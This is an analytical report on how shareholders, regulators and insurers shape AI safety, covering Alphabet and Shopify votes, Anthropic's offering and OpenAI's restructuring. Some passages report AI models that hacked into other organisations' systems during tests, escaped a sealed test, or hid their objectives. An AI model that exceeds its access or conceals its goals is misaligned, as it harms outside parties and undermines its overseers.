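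Shopify (2026) recorded 235 million votes for the proposal and 1.46 billion against, or 13.86 per cent support. SHARE had expected to lose because in 2022 shareholders approved a special share that gave the chief executive, Tobi Lütke, 40 per cent of the voting power. The meeting counted 1.77 billion votes, including those that brokers held but could not cast on this item, so Lütke had at least 709 million. If he voted them all against the proposal, support among everyone else was about 24 per cent, or higher if some shareholders stayed away, because he then had more than 709 million votes.

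The same method gives a fairer picture of the other AI proposals on Alphabet's ballot.

| Proposal, June 2026 | Support as counted | Estimated support without Class B (Alphabet) or Lütke's votes (Shopify) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: one vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet: oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: Proposal 11 | 6.0% | 18.5% |
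| Alphabet: AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Shopify: responsible-AI policy | 13.9% | 24% or more |

Founders' votes are not the only obstacle to AI proposals. Almost all of Alphabet's outside shareholders wanted equal voting rights, yet most of them voted against every AI proposal. In the model by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, small shareholders who care even slightly about others should support a safeguard with large benefits. The results do not refute the model, because these proposals offered a report or a policy whose benefits nobody had estimated, and fund managers cast most of the votes on savers' behalf. But they suggest that equal voting rights alone would not produce majorities for AI safety.

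### What investors want in 2027

SOC Investment Group has filed four proposals for next year's meetings, all on financial questions. In them, SOC asks how much revenue AI brings in and how much it would have to bring in to earn a competitive return on the spending. None of the proposals addresses safety, although SOC writes that the leading AI developers acknowledge risks to society that may be existential.

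SOC's letters have a similar emphasis. It raised accounting concerns about SpaceX with the SEC, questioned the independence of Nvidia's board, and asked three banks to postpone Anthropic's share offering, which went ahead in November. Its published reasons mostly concern spending, profits and governance.

Better information about returns could improve or harm safety. A company that had to publish a revenue target might release products faster to reach it. If the figures were poor, investors might instead press it to slow its spending. Filers other than SOC may also ask about safety before the season starts.

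### Founders' control

Some founders hold enough votes to ignore shareholder requests on AI. Glass Lewis puts the voting power of Meta's founder at 60.8 per cent. Anthropic's listing also left its founders with a majority of votes on most questions. Shopify is less extreme, since its other shareholders could have passed the AI policy with about 86 per cent of their votes.

Alphabet's board defends its share structure by saying it allows strategic flexibility, and there is also a safety argument for it. A founder who can't be outvoted can delay a product or pay for unprofitable research without fearing a shareholder revolt. If outside investors mostly ask about returns, giving them more power might make a company less careful. People who buy low-vote shares also know they are getting less voting power.

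But the same protection covers a founder who cuts safety work. Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance while Page and Brin held a majority of the votes, and outside shareholders could not reverse the decision. Whether founder control helps safety advocates therefore depends on what the particular founders choose to do.

Some pension funds are trying a more modest reform. In June 2026 they set up a working group to write guidance on disclosing votes by share class, according to Professional Pensions' *Pension schemes form working group to tackle dual-class share disclosure* (2026). Such disclosure would replace estimates like those above with actual figures. Investors seem less enthusiastic about disclosure than about equal votes, since proposals to disclose results by class averaged 17.3 per cent support in 2026, compared with 28.4 per cent for proposals to abolish unequal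 shares.

### The SEC's retreat

A company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement used to ask SEC staff whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff stopped judging most of these requests. To get a letter of no objection, a company now only has to state that it has a reasonable basis for doing so.

Companies sought to exclude 26 per cent of proposals in 2026, down from 42 per cent in 2025. Tonello thinks fear of lawsuits may partly explain the drop. Filers brought six lawsuits over excluded proposals. Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025, and SEC staff agreed on five. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote.

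The SEC (2026) went further in September and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules. It argues that Congress never gave it the authority to make such a rule, that many of the original justifications have proved wrong, and that the rule may have discouraged states from writing their own. According to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), the SEC expects savings of $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal.

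Recent voting gives the SEC some support. Of the 398 proposals of all kinds that went to a vote at large and medium-sized American companies in the first half of 2026, only 30 won a majority, and one person, John Chevedden, filed about 70 per cent of the governance proposals. DragonGC's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* asks whether the process has become "an expensive soapbox". But the cost argument is weak for the largest AI companies. At $49,000 each, Alphabet's ten proposals cost it about half a million dollars in a year when its net income was $132 billion. The argument about legal authority does not depend on cost, and a court could accept it even if proposals were useful.

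McRitchie, a long-standing campaigner for shareholder rights, objects that the SEC put no value on the benefits. He cites a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3 per cent rise in the share price. That finding is weak evidence about AI proposals, which ask for different things and do not pass. His more relevant point is that shareholders can use proposals to warn companies about risks at low cost, before those risks cause losses.

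Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* notes that no American state now requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, so boards could refuse to publish them. In Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*, investors said they feared a race to the bottom, in which states compete to please management. The SEC also plans to end the public notices that investors file to urge others to vote a certain way. Zevin Asset Management (2026) used one to argue for Proposal 11.

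The public comment period closed on 20 November. A final decision could come before the 2027 meetings, and SOC's four proposals might then never reach a ballot. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) cites experts who say a court could still pause the repeal. Canadian shareholders would keep their right to file because it comes from Canadian law. They need as little as $2,000 of shares, so Shopify could face the same request again even if Alphabet did not.

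### The backlash against investor coalitions

Investors who act together face a separate legal threat. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest fund managers, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. The managers denied it. In February 2025 SEC staff said that a large investor may lose the right to report its stake on a simpler form if it makes its votes for directors depend on whether a company adopts a particular policy. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly paused their meetings with companies.

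The pressure seems to have worked. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Proxy Season Review* (2025) says that companies' largest investors may have been reluctant to share their views with them that year. According to Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, ISS recommended voting for 12 per cent of environmental and social proposals in 2025, down from more than half in 2024. Mishra's likely reasons for the falling support include fear of a political backlash, better disclosure by companies and more prescriptive proposals.

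Critics of the coalitions argue that fund managers vote with other people's savings, and that many of those savers want only a good return. They add that antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, and that a shareholder with stakes in all of them could arrange the same thing. Investors reply that asking a company to explain its risks does not restrict anyone's output, and that universal owners, who hold shares across the whole market, lose money when one company harms others.

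Proposal 11 asked one company for one report, so it probably carried little antitrust risk. A coalition that asked every frontier developer to delay its next model would be asking competitors to hold back output together, much as the states allege happened in the coal case. Large investors therefore have the most reason to avoid the requests that might do most to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Has a vote changed a safety practice?

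There appears to be no documented case of a company changing how it tests, secures or releases AI systems because of a shareholder vote. McLauchlan likewise finds that few proposals on responsible AI have led to meaningful action.

The best candidate for a change won by a shareholder proposal is Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, which its board created in October 2025. The board later cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on its audit committee's charter. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts this as the one case in which a proposal changed what the company did. But a better explanation is the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit, mentioned in the supporting text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. To end the suit, which concerned its antitrust record, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to compliance reforms that included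 a board committee for risk and compliance. If that is why the committee exists, a lawsuit unrelated to AI achieved what the proposal asked for. The committee met once in 2025, and its existence does not show that any product was tested differently.

Researchers usually measure the effect of shareholder votes by comparing proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed, as Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe did, because companies on either side of the line are otherwise alike. This method can't be used for the AI proposals of 2026, since none came close to 50 per cent support. Researchers could instead compare companies that received the same request with similar companies that did not. In 2026 both Alphabet and Meta faced a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, on the data used to train AI, and many similar companies did not. If only Alphabet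 and Meta then tightened their data practices, the proposal would be a plausible cause. If all the companies did so in the same year, a new law or a court ruling would be more likely.

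## Two cases: Anthropic's share offering and OpenAI's restructuring

Shareholder proposals come after investors have put in their money. Investors should have more influence while a company is still raising funds, and two frontier developers have recently sought large sums. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest offering on record. OpenAI spent much of 2025 changing its corporate structure, largely because its investors had made their funding conditional on the change.

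### What a prospectus must disclose

A company that offers shares to the American public for the first time must register them with the SEC on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business to buyers. SEC rules require the company to explain the material factors that make the investment risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The SEC reviews the document but does not vouch for it, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that claiming otherwise is a crime.

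Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration documents contain a false statement of material fact or omit a material fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages cover the fall from the offer price, minus any part the defendants prove had another cause. Buyers of Anthropic's offering bought 1.127 billion shares at $83. If the prospectus had omitted a serious security breach, and the news had cut the price to $60, they could have claimed up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total.

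The State of AI, a news site, argues that this liability makes the warnings in a prospectus more serious than Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk, which did the company little harm and helped its brand. That is partly right, but buyers sue over dangers a company left out and rarely over ones it exaggerated. Lawyers therefore have every reason to list anything that might go wrong, and a long list doesn't show how likely the managers think each item is.

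A company runs a legal risk if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. A federal appeals court allowed investors' suits against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 to go ahead partly for that reason. These rulings probably encourage AI companies to report real incidents alongside hypothetical ones.

The SEC also punishes false claims about AI, which lawyers call AI-washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system to drive-through restaurants, had claimed its system eliminated the need for staff to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised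 over $42 million, with passing off the work of contractors as AI. Nate was a private company, so a start-up that lies to a venture fund can face the same charges. These cases all concerned what a company's AI could do. Regulators don't appear to have brought a case over a false claim about safety testing, although the same law would apply if the claim mattered to investors.

### What Anthropic told buyers

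Anthropic's risk section runs to more than 90 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic tells buyers that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company also admits that people have already bypassed its safeguards, and that its best models could meaningfully help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon.

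Anthropic's models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, could undermine that research. Anthropic may also become worse at measuring how well aligned its models are, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. The company also warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

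Some of the warnings describe real events. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, made itself an administrator, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

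Anthropic says that its success depends on building the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the whole document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also says that Anthropic's plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which governs its safety work, has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

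The filing also presents Anthropic's caution as a business risk. In February 2026 the company refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic now warns prospective shareholders that the dispute could drive customers away. An investor concerned only with profit could therefore object to a safety limit as readily as to a safety failure.

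Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus counts harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second statement of the harm its products could do to everyone else. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

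A prospectus is a good source for what a company knows and fears, but it commits the company to very little. If Anthropic rushed its safety tests next year, it could say it had warned buyers that safety might fall behind.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table draws on the filing and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

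| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
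| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Unequal voting rights also protect the founders of Alphabet and Meta, but Anthropic's arrangement is unusual because its founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity but will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes. If most of them can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. They lose this voting share once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that until then they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

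The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, and their task is to balance its commercial aims with its public purpose. Anthropic describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees are the chief executive of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety, and finds that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together.

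Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, a threshold even a small pension fund could meet. A suit over a rushed release would be hard to win, because the directors need only show that they made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved.

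### What investors paid

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the company's public-benefit duty. No discount was visible in November. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the shares were priced at $83, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had expected, and that the offer grew from 825 million shares to 980 million. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

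The offering raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares privately, also at $83 a share. They cost the same as Class A shares partly because they generally convert to Class A when their holder sells them to an outsider, and partly because buyers had little reason to pay extra for votes that could not change anything.

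The sceptics Krudy quoted had financial doubts. Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation too high, given the unknowns about Anthropic's market and its defences against competitors. The price doesn't prove that investors approve of the Trust or the founders' control, because nobody can observe what the shares would have fetched without them. It does show that investors will pay a very large sum to a company that gives them no power over its safety decisions.

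Strong demand also doesn't mean that buyers dismissed the warnings. An investor can't escape human extinction by owning different shares, so even someone who thought it likely would have no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic's. The risk of a smaller disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic but spare its competitors should lower the price. The risk of extinction may therefore affect the share price less than smaller risks do, even though it matters most to the public.

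### The training delay and the share price

On 30 November, seven trading days into its listing, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that it might extend the delay if progress by January was too slow. It was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. The shares opened about 7 per cent higher.

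The delay is a change in conduct. If Mowshowitz read the filing correctly, it is also a surprising one, because Anthropic slowed down alone five weeks after implying that it would not. But there is no public sign that investors asked for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. He made a similar case in September, two months before the company had any public shareholders.

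At most, the share price could show whether investors punished the delay. The shares closed at $106.45, up 15.86 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If investors had seen the delay only as lost revenue, the price should have fallen.

Economists would usually test this with an event study, which first subtracts the movement that the market explains. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45 per cent that day, so if Anthropic's shares normally move twice as much as the index, the market accounts for 2.9 points and leaves about 13. Economists would then compare those 13 points with the stock's ordinary daily swings, usually measured over several months. Anthropic had only six earlier days of trading, and 13 points is not remarkable next to the swings in that period. On 24 November the shares fell 9 per cent and dropped below the offer price,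 in a sell-off that also took 8 per cent off two other AI companies, as Moadel (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*. They then rose 11 per cent on the Friday before the announcement.

The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Anthropic had roughly 18 billion shares, so a gain of about $14.60 on each added more than $260 billion to its value. A six-week postponement is very unlikely to be worth that much on its own.

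Investors had other news to consider. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company did not confirm. An analyst at the bank Baird began covering the shares that week with a buy rating, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), and expected the company to benefit because the mood about AI had become too gloomy. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) also cites the approaching launch of futures on the stock. Besides the delay, the announcement included a call from Amodei for laws that would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. A buyer might have liked the prospect of slower rivals, or taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be exceptionally powerful.

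A better test would cover many such announcements by different developers and measure both the company's and its rivals' share prices in the minutes after each one. If investors rewarded caution for its own sake, a delay at one company should not lower its share price, even when competitors did not delay.

Anthropic also had enough cash to ignore the market that day. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion, and the public and private share sales added almost $118 billion. Its suppliers may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and according to Mills some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Anthropic could easily afford a short delay, but a long one would leave it paying for computers that earned nothing.

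In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that commercial incentives can make AI's risks worse, but that a careful company can succeed and get rivals to compete on safety. David Karpf responds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a race for market share and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst outcomes, and that Anthropic is winning that race.

### What OpenAI's investors asked for

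OpenAI's investors once accepted even weaker rights than Anthropic's investors have. A non-profit controlled the company they invested in, and a cap limited their profits. OpenAI's website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed a reported $10 billion on those terms in January 2023, without a seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors could not vote to reverse the decision, but Microsoft, one of those investors, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The staff also had money at stake, because the venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed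 him left the board.

This is a clear example of capital overruling a safety decision only if the board dismissed Altman over safety. A law firm's review for the new board concluded that the reason was a breakdown of trust, not safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whichever account is right, the board could not in practice use its most important power once investors and employees opposed it.

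Investors set formal conditions in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. According to press reports, they could ask for their money back if the company did not convert into a more conventional business within two years. Reuters had reported that the valuation depended on removing the profit cap. OpenAI in turn asked investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic. The round was popular enough for the company to make such demands, as the theory of competing funds predicts.

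In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round for OpenAI of up to $40 billion. SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

None of the reported conditions required a safety test, a security measure or a limit on releases, though the contracts are private and may contain some. But the main condition was indirectly relevant to safety, because OpenAI's first plan for meeting it, published in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control. The non-profit's board was the only body with a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI argued that it needed conventional shares to raise enough money for advanced AI, and that a richer non-profit could do more good. Former employees and other critics replied that the public would lose its main protection.

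### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general in the United States are responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI's non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say in its restructuring. In May 2025, after talks with their offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Four months later, the two officials wrote to the company about deaths linked to conversations with chatbots, including a Californian teenager's suicide, and told it that its products had to become safer.

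The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025 and removed the profit cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27 per cent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, published the terms on which she would not object to the restructuring, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with the company.

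| Condition | Who set it | What OpenAI risked by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to a conventional structure within two years | Investors in the 2024 round | Having to return their money |
| Finish restructuring by the end of 2025 | SoftBank | Up to $20 billion of new money |
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Attorneys general | A court challenge to the restructuring |
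| Directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security | Attorneys general | The same |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds allow | Attorneys general | The same |
| Continued measures to reduce risks to teenagers | California's attorney general | The same |

Only the attorneys general asked for anything that dealt directly with dangerous models, but their terms are weaker than they look. In September 2024, OpenAI had already given its safety committee the power to delay releases, so the attorneys general made an existing power harder to remove. They did not specify any tests that a model must pass. The Foundation and the company also began with nearly the same directors. Delaware required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, to be off the company's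 board within a year, which still allowed a large overlap.

The investors' deadline probably helped the attorneys general. OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if they sued and the case ran past December, so it had good reason to accept their terms quickly. SoftBank paid the rest of its money after those terms became public. Its main condition was about shares and profits, and it evidently did not see a committee with the power to stop a release as a reason to withdraw.

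Anthropic's investors also accepted a Trust that the founders had designed. The two cases are useful evidence that investors will accept safeguards proposed by others, since founders and officials often fear that such safeguards will deter investment. But the officials' influence over OpenAI came from charity law. Google, Meta and most other developers never had a charity as a parent, so a state attorney general has no similar power over them when they raise money.

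## Insurance exclusions and AI-specific policies

Insurers have a more direct reason than investors to care how safe an AI system is, because they pay when it causes an insured loss. Yet most insurers have asked their clients little about AI. For years they covered AI losses unintentionally, and in 2026 many obtained permission to exclude them. A small group of specialists sells policies that explicitly cover AI, but only some of them test a client's system first.

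### Silent cover

A general liability policy covers certain harms, such as injuries and property damage, whatever their cause. If the policy doesn't mention AI, it also covers those harms when AI causes them, which insurers call silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a factory whose badly calibrated AI vision system passes a run of defective goods before anyone notices. The manufacturer then faces thousands of identical claims, and its insurer may never have known that software inspected the goods.

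Insurers know little about their clients' AI systems because they seldom ask. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market. The survey's organisers concluded that insurers collect little data on clients' use of AI, and that most answers rested on opinion. An insurer without this data charges the same premium whether or not a client tests its AI, so its cover creates a risk of moral hazard.

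Clients can't rely on silent cover either. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, explains that cover usually depends on how the person suing describes the harm. A lawsuit over a hiring tool would fall under employment cover if it alleged discrimination, but under a technology policy if it alleged that the software was defective.

Coverage can also depend on how a policy defines a single word. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Allen reports that a review written with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or a contractor, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does.

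### What the standard exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most American general liability policies are based. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the insurance agents' association Big I, insurers asked the office for a way to avoid AI losses. The office responded with three optional endorsements, which are amendments that an insurer can attach to a policy, and made them available in January 2026.

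| Form | Policy it amends | Losses it removes when they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel and some copyright infringement in advertisements. Suppose a garden centre chain's chatbot tells a customer to mix two chemicals, and the fumes injure him. The chain also publishes an AI-written advertisement that libels a competitor. Its insurer would pay for neither under CG 40 47, and only for the injury under CG 40 48. CG 35 08 matters most to a manufacturer that insures its products under a separate policy.

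The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data and able to create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. Trout and colleagues find this definition workable for an exclusion, but note that it groups chatbots that only answer prompts with agents that plan and act. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

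The definition leaves some cases unclear. A credit-scoring model that returns a number arguably creates a "response", although few people would call it generative. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. If an employee used a chatbot to draft the assembly instructions for a shelf that later collapsed, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Insurance Journal that there is no leading case yet on how courts will read these clauses.

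### Berkley's broader wording

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote its own "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, errors and omissions insurance (which pays for professional mistakes) and fiduciary insurance. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of any AI, generative or not, by anyone. Allen notes that "alleged" matters because the insurer can invoke the clause if the person suing merely asserts that AI was involved.

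According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also removes cover for claims that a company failed to spot AI-generated content from someone else, claims that it breached a legal duty concerning AI, and claims about its own AI policies and procedures. Directors would therefore lose their cover if shareholders sued them for neglecting AI risk or for having an inadequate AI policy, even if they had written it carefully. Fenwick reports similar wording in several insurers' employment policies.

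Insurers have reason to prefer a clause this broad, because a narrower one would require them to work out which uses of AI are dangerous.

### Filings, approvals and use

American insurers generally have to file changes to their ordinary commercial policies with state regulators. Allen counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine.

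Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the requests for AI exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing the news site The Information, reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. The figure is a share of requests, so it doesn't measure how many policies now contain an exclusion.

Nobody appears to have published how many insurers have adopted AI exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know. AIG has stated that it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed, but the broker Gallagher says exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use the standard forms immediately, but his company sells cover to replace what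 they exclude. McMullin also expects rapid adoption, though she adds that an insurer with a sweeping exclusion may lose clients to one without.

Counts of filings understate how much insurers are cutting back coverage of AI risks. Some "surplus lines" insurers, which cover unusual risks and mostly don't need regulators to approve their policy forms, already use AI exclusions. Fenwick warns that other insurers narrow their coverage by revising definitions or reading old clauses more strictly, and that a policyholder may find out only when it makes a claim.

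A chart by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, exaggerates insurers' retreat from AI risks. It compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". But each kind of insurance has always covered only a few kinds of loss. An employment policy wouldn't pay for a privacy breach even if no AI were involved. A company that holds all the usual policies may still have cover for many of the 14 losses. Allen, who reproduces the chart, gives injuries, privacy breaches and discrimination in hiring as examples.

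### Policies that name AI

Affirmative cover explicitly insures against AI losses. The oldest product is aiSure, which the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold since 2018. Munich Re and the client agree on a level of accuracy for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system falls below it. One policy covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. If the agreed level were 95 per cent and the tool's accuracy fell to 91, the claim would depend mostly on a measurement, which leaves less to argue about than a lawsuit would.

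Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a broader liability policy in April 2025. It writes policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, including Chaucer and Axis Capital. Armilla says the policy pays legal costs and damages when an AI system does not perform as intended, for example by inventing facts. In January 2026 it raised the limit to $25 million per client. Lloyd's says in *Armilla AI* that the company decides whom to insure by evaluating and auditing applicants' models.

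Testudo also sells through Lloyd's, and launched its policy in January 2026. The policy covers suits over injury, libel, copyright infringement and leaked data caused by generative AI. Big I told agents that Testudo would not require "invasive, time-consuming audits" and would not initially insure companies that develop generative AI or customise foundation models for sale.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, requires much more of its clients. It bases cover on AIUC-1, a standard it wrote for AI agents, and offers limits of up to $50 million. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

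| Seller | What leads to a payment | Reported limit per client | Check before cover starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Accuracy falls below an agreed level | Not published | Munich Re's own evaluation |
| Armilla | The AI performs worse than intended and someone claims | $25 million | Model evaluation and audit |
| Testudo | A suit over the output of generative AI | Not published | No invasive audit |
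| AIUC | Losses from invented facts, leaked data or an agent's faulty actions | $50 million | AIUC-1 certification |

Larger insurers have added AI to existing policies. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement covers only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which leaves out the far larger number that use a service such as ChatGPT. Allen explains that an underwriter can check the training data and testing of a model its client controls, but not of one that another company provides.

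Most of what is known about AI-specific coverage comes from insurers' advertising. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers specialise. Munich Re, for example, emphasises declining performance, while Coalition emphasises deepfakes. Leung and colleagues coded what insurers publicly claim to cover, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit, since the contracts may promise less.

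### One policy from application to claim

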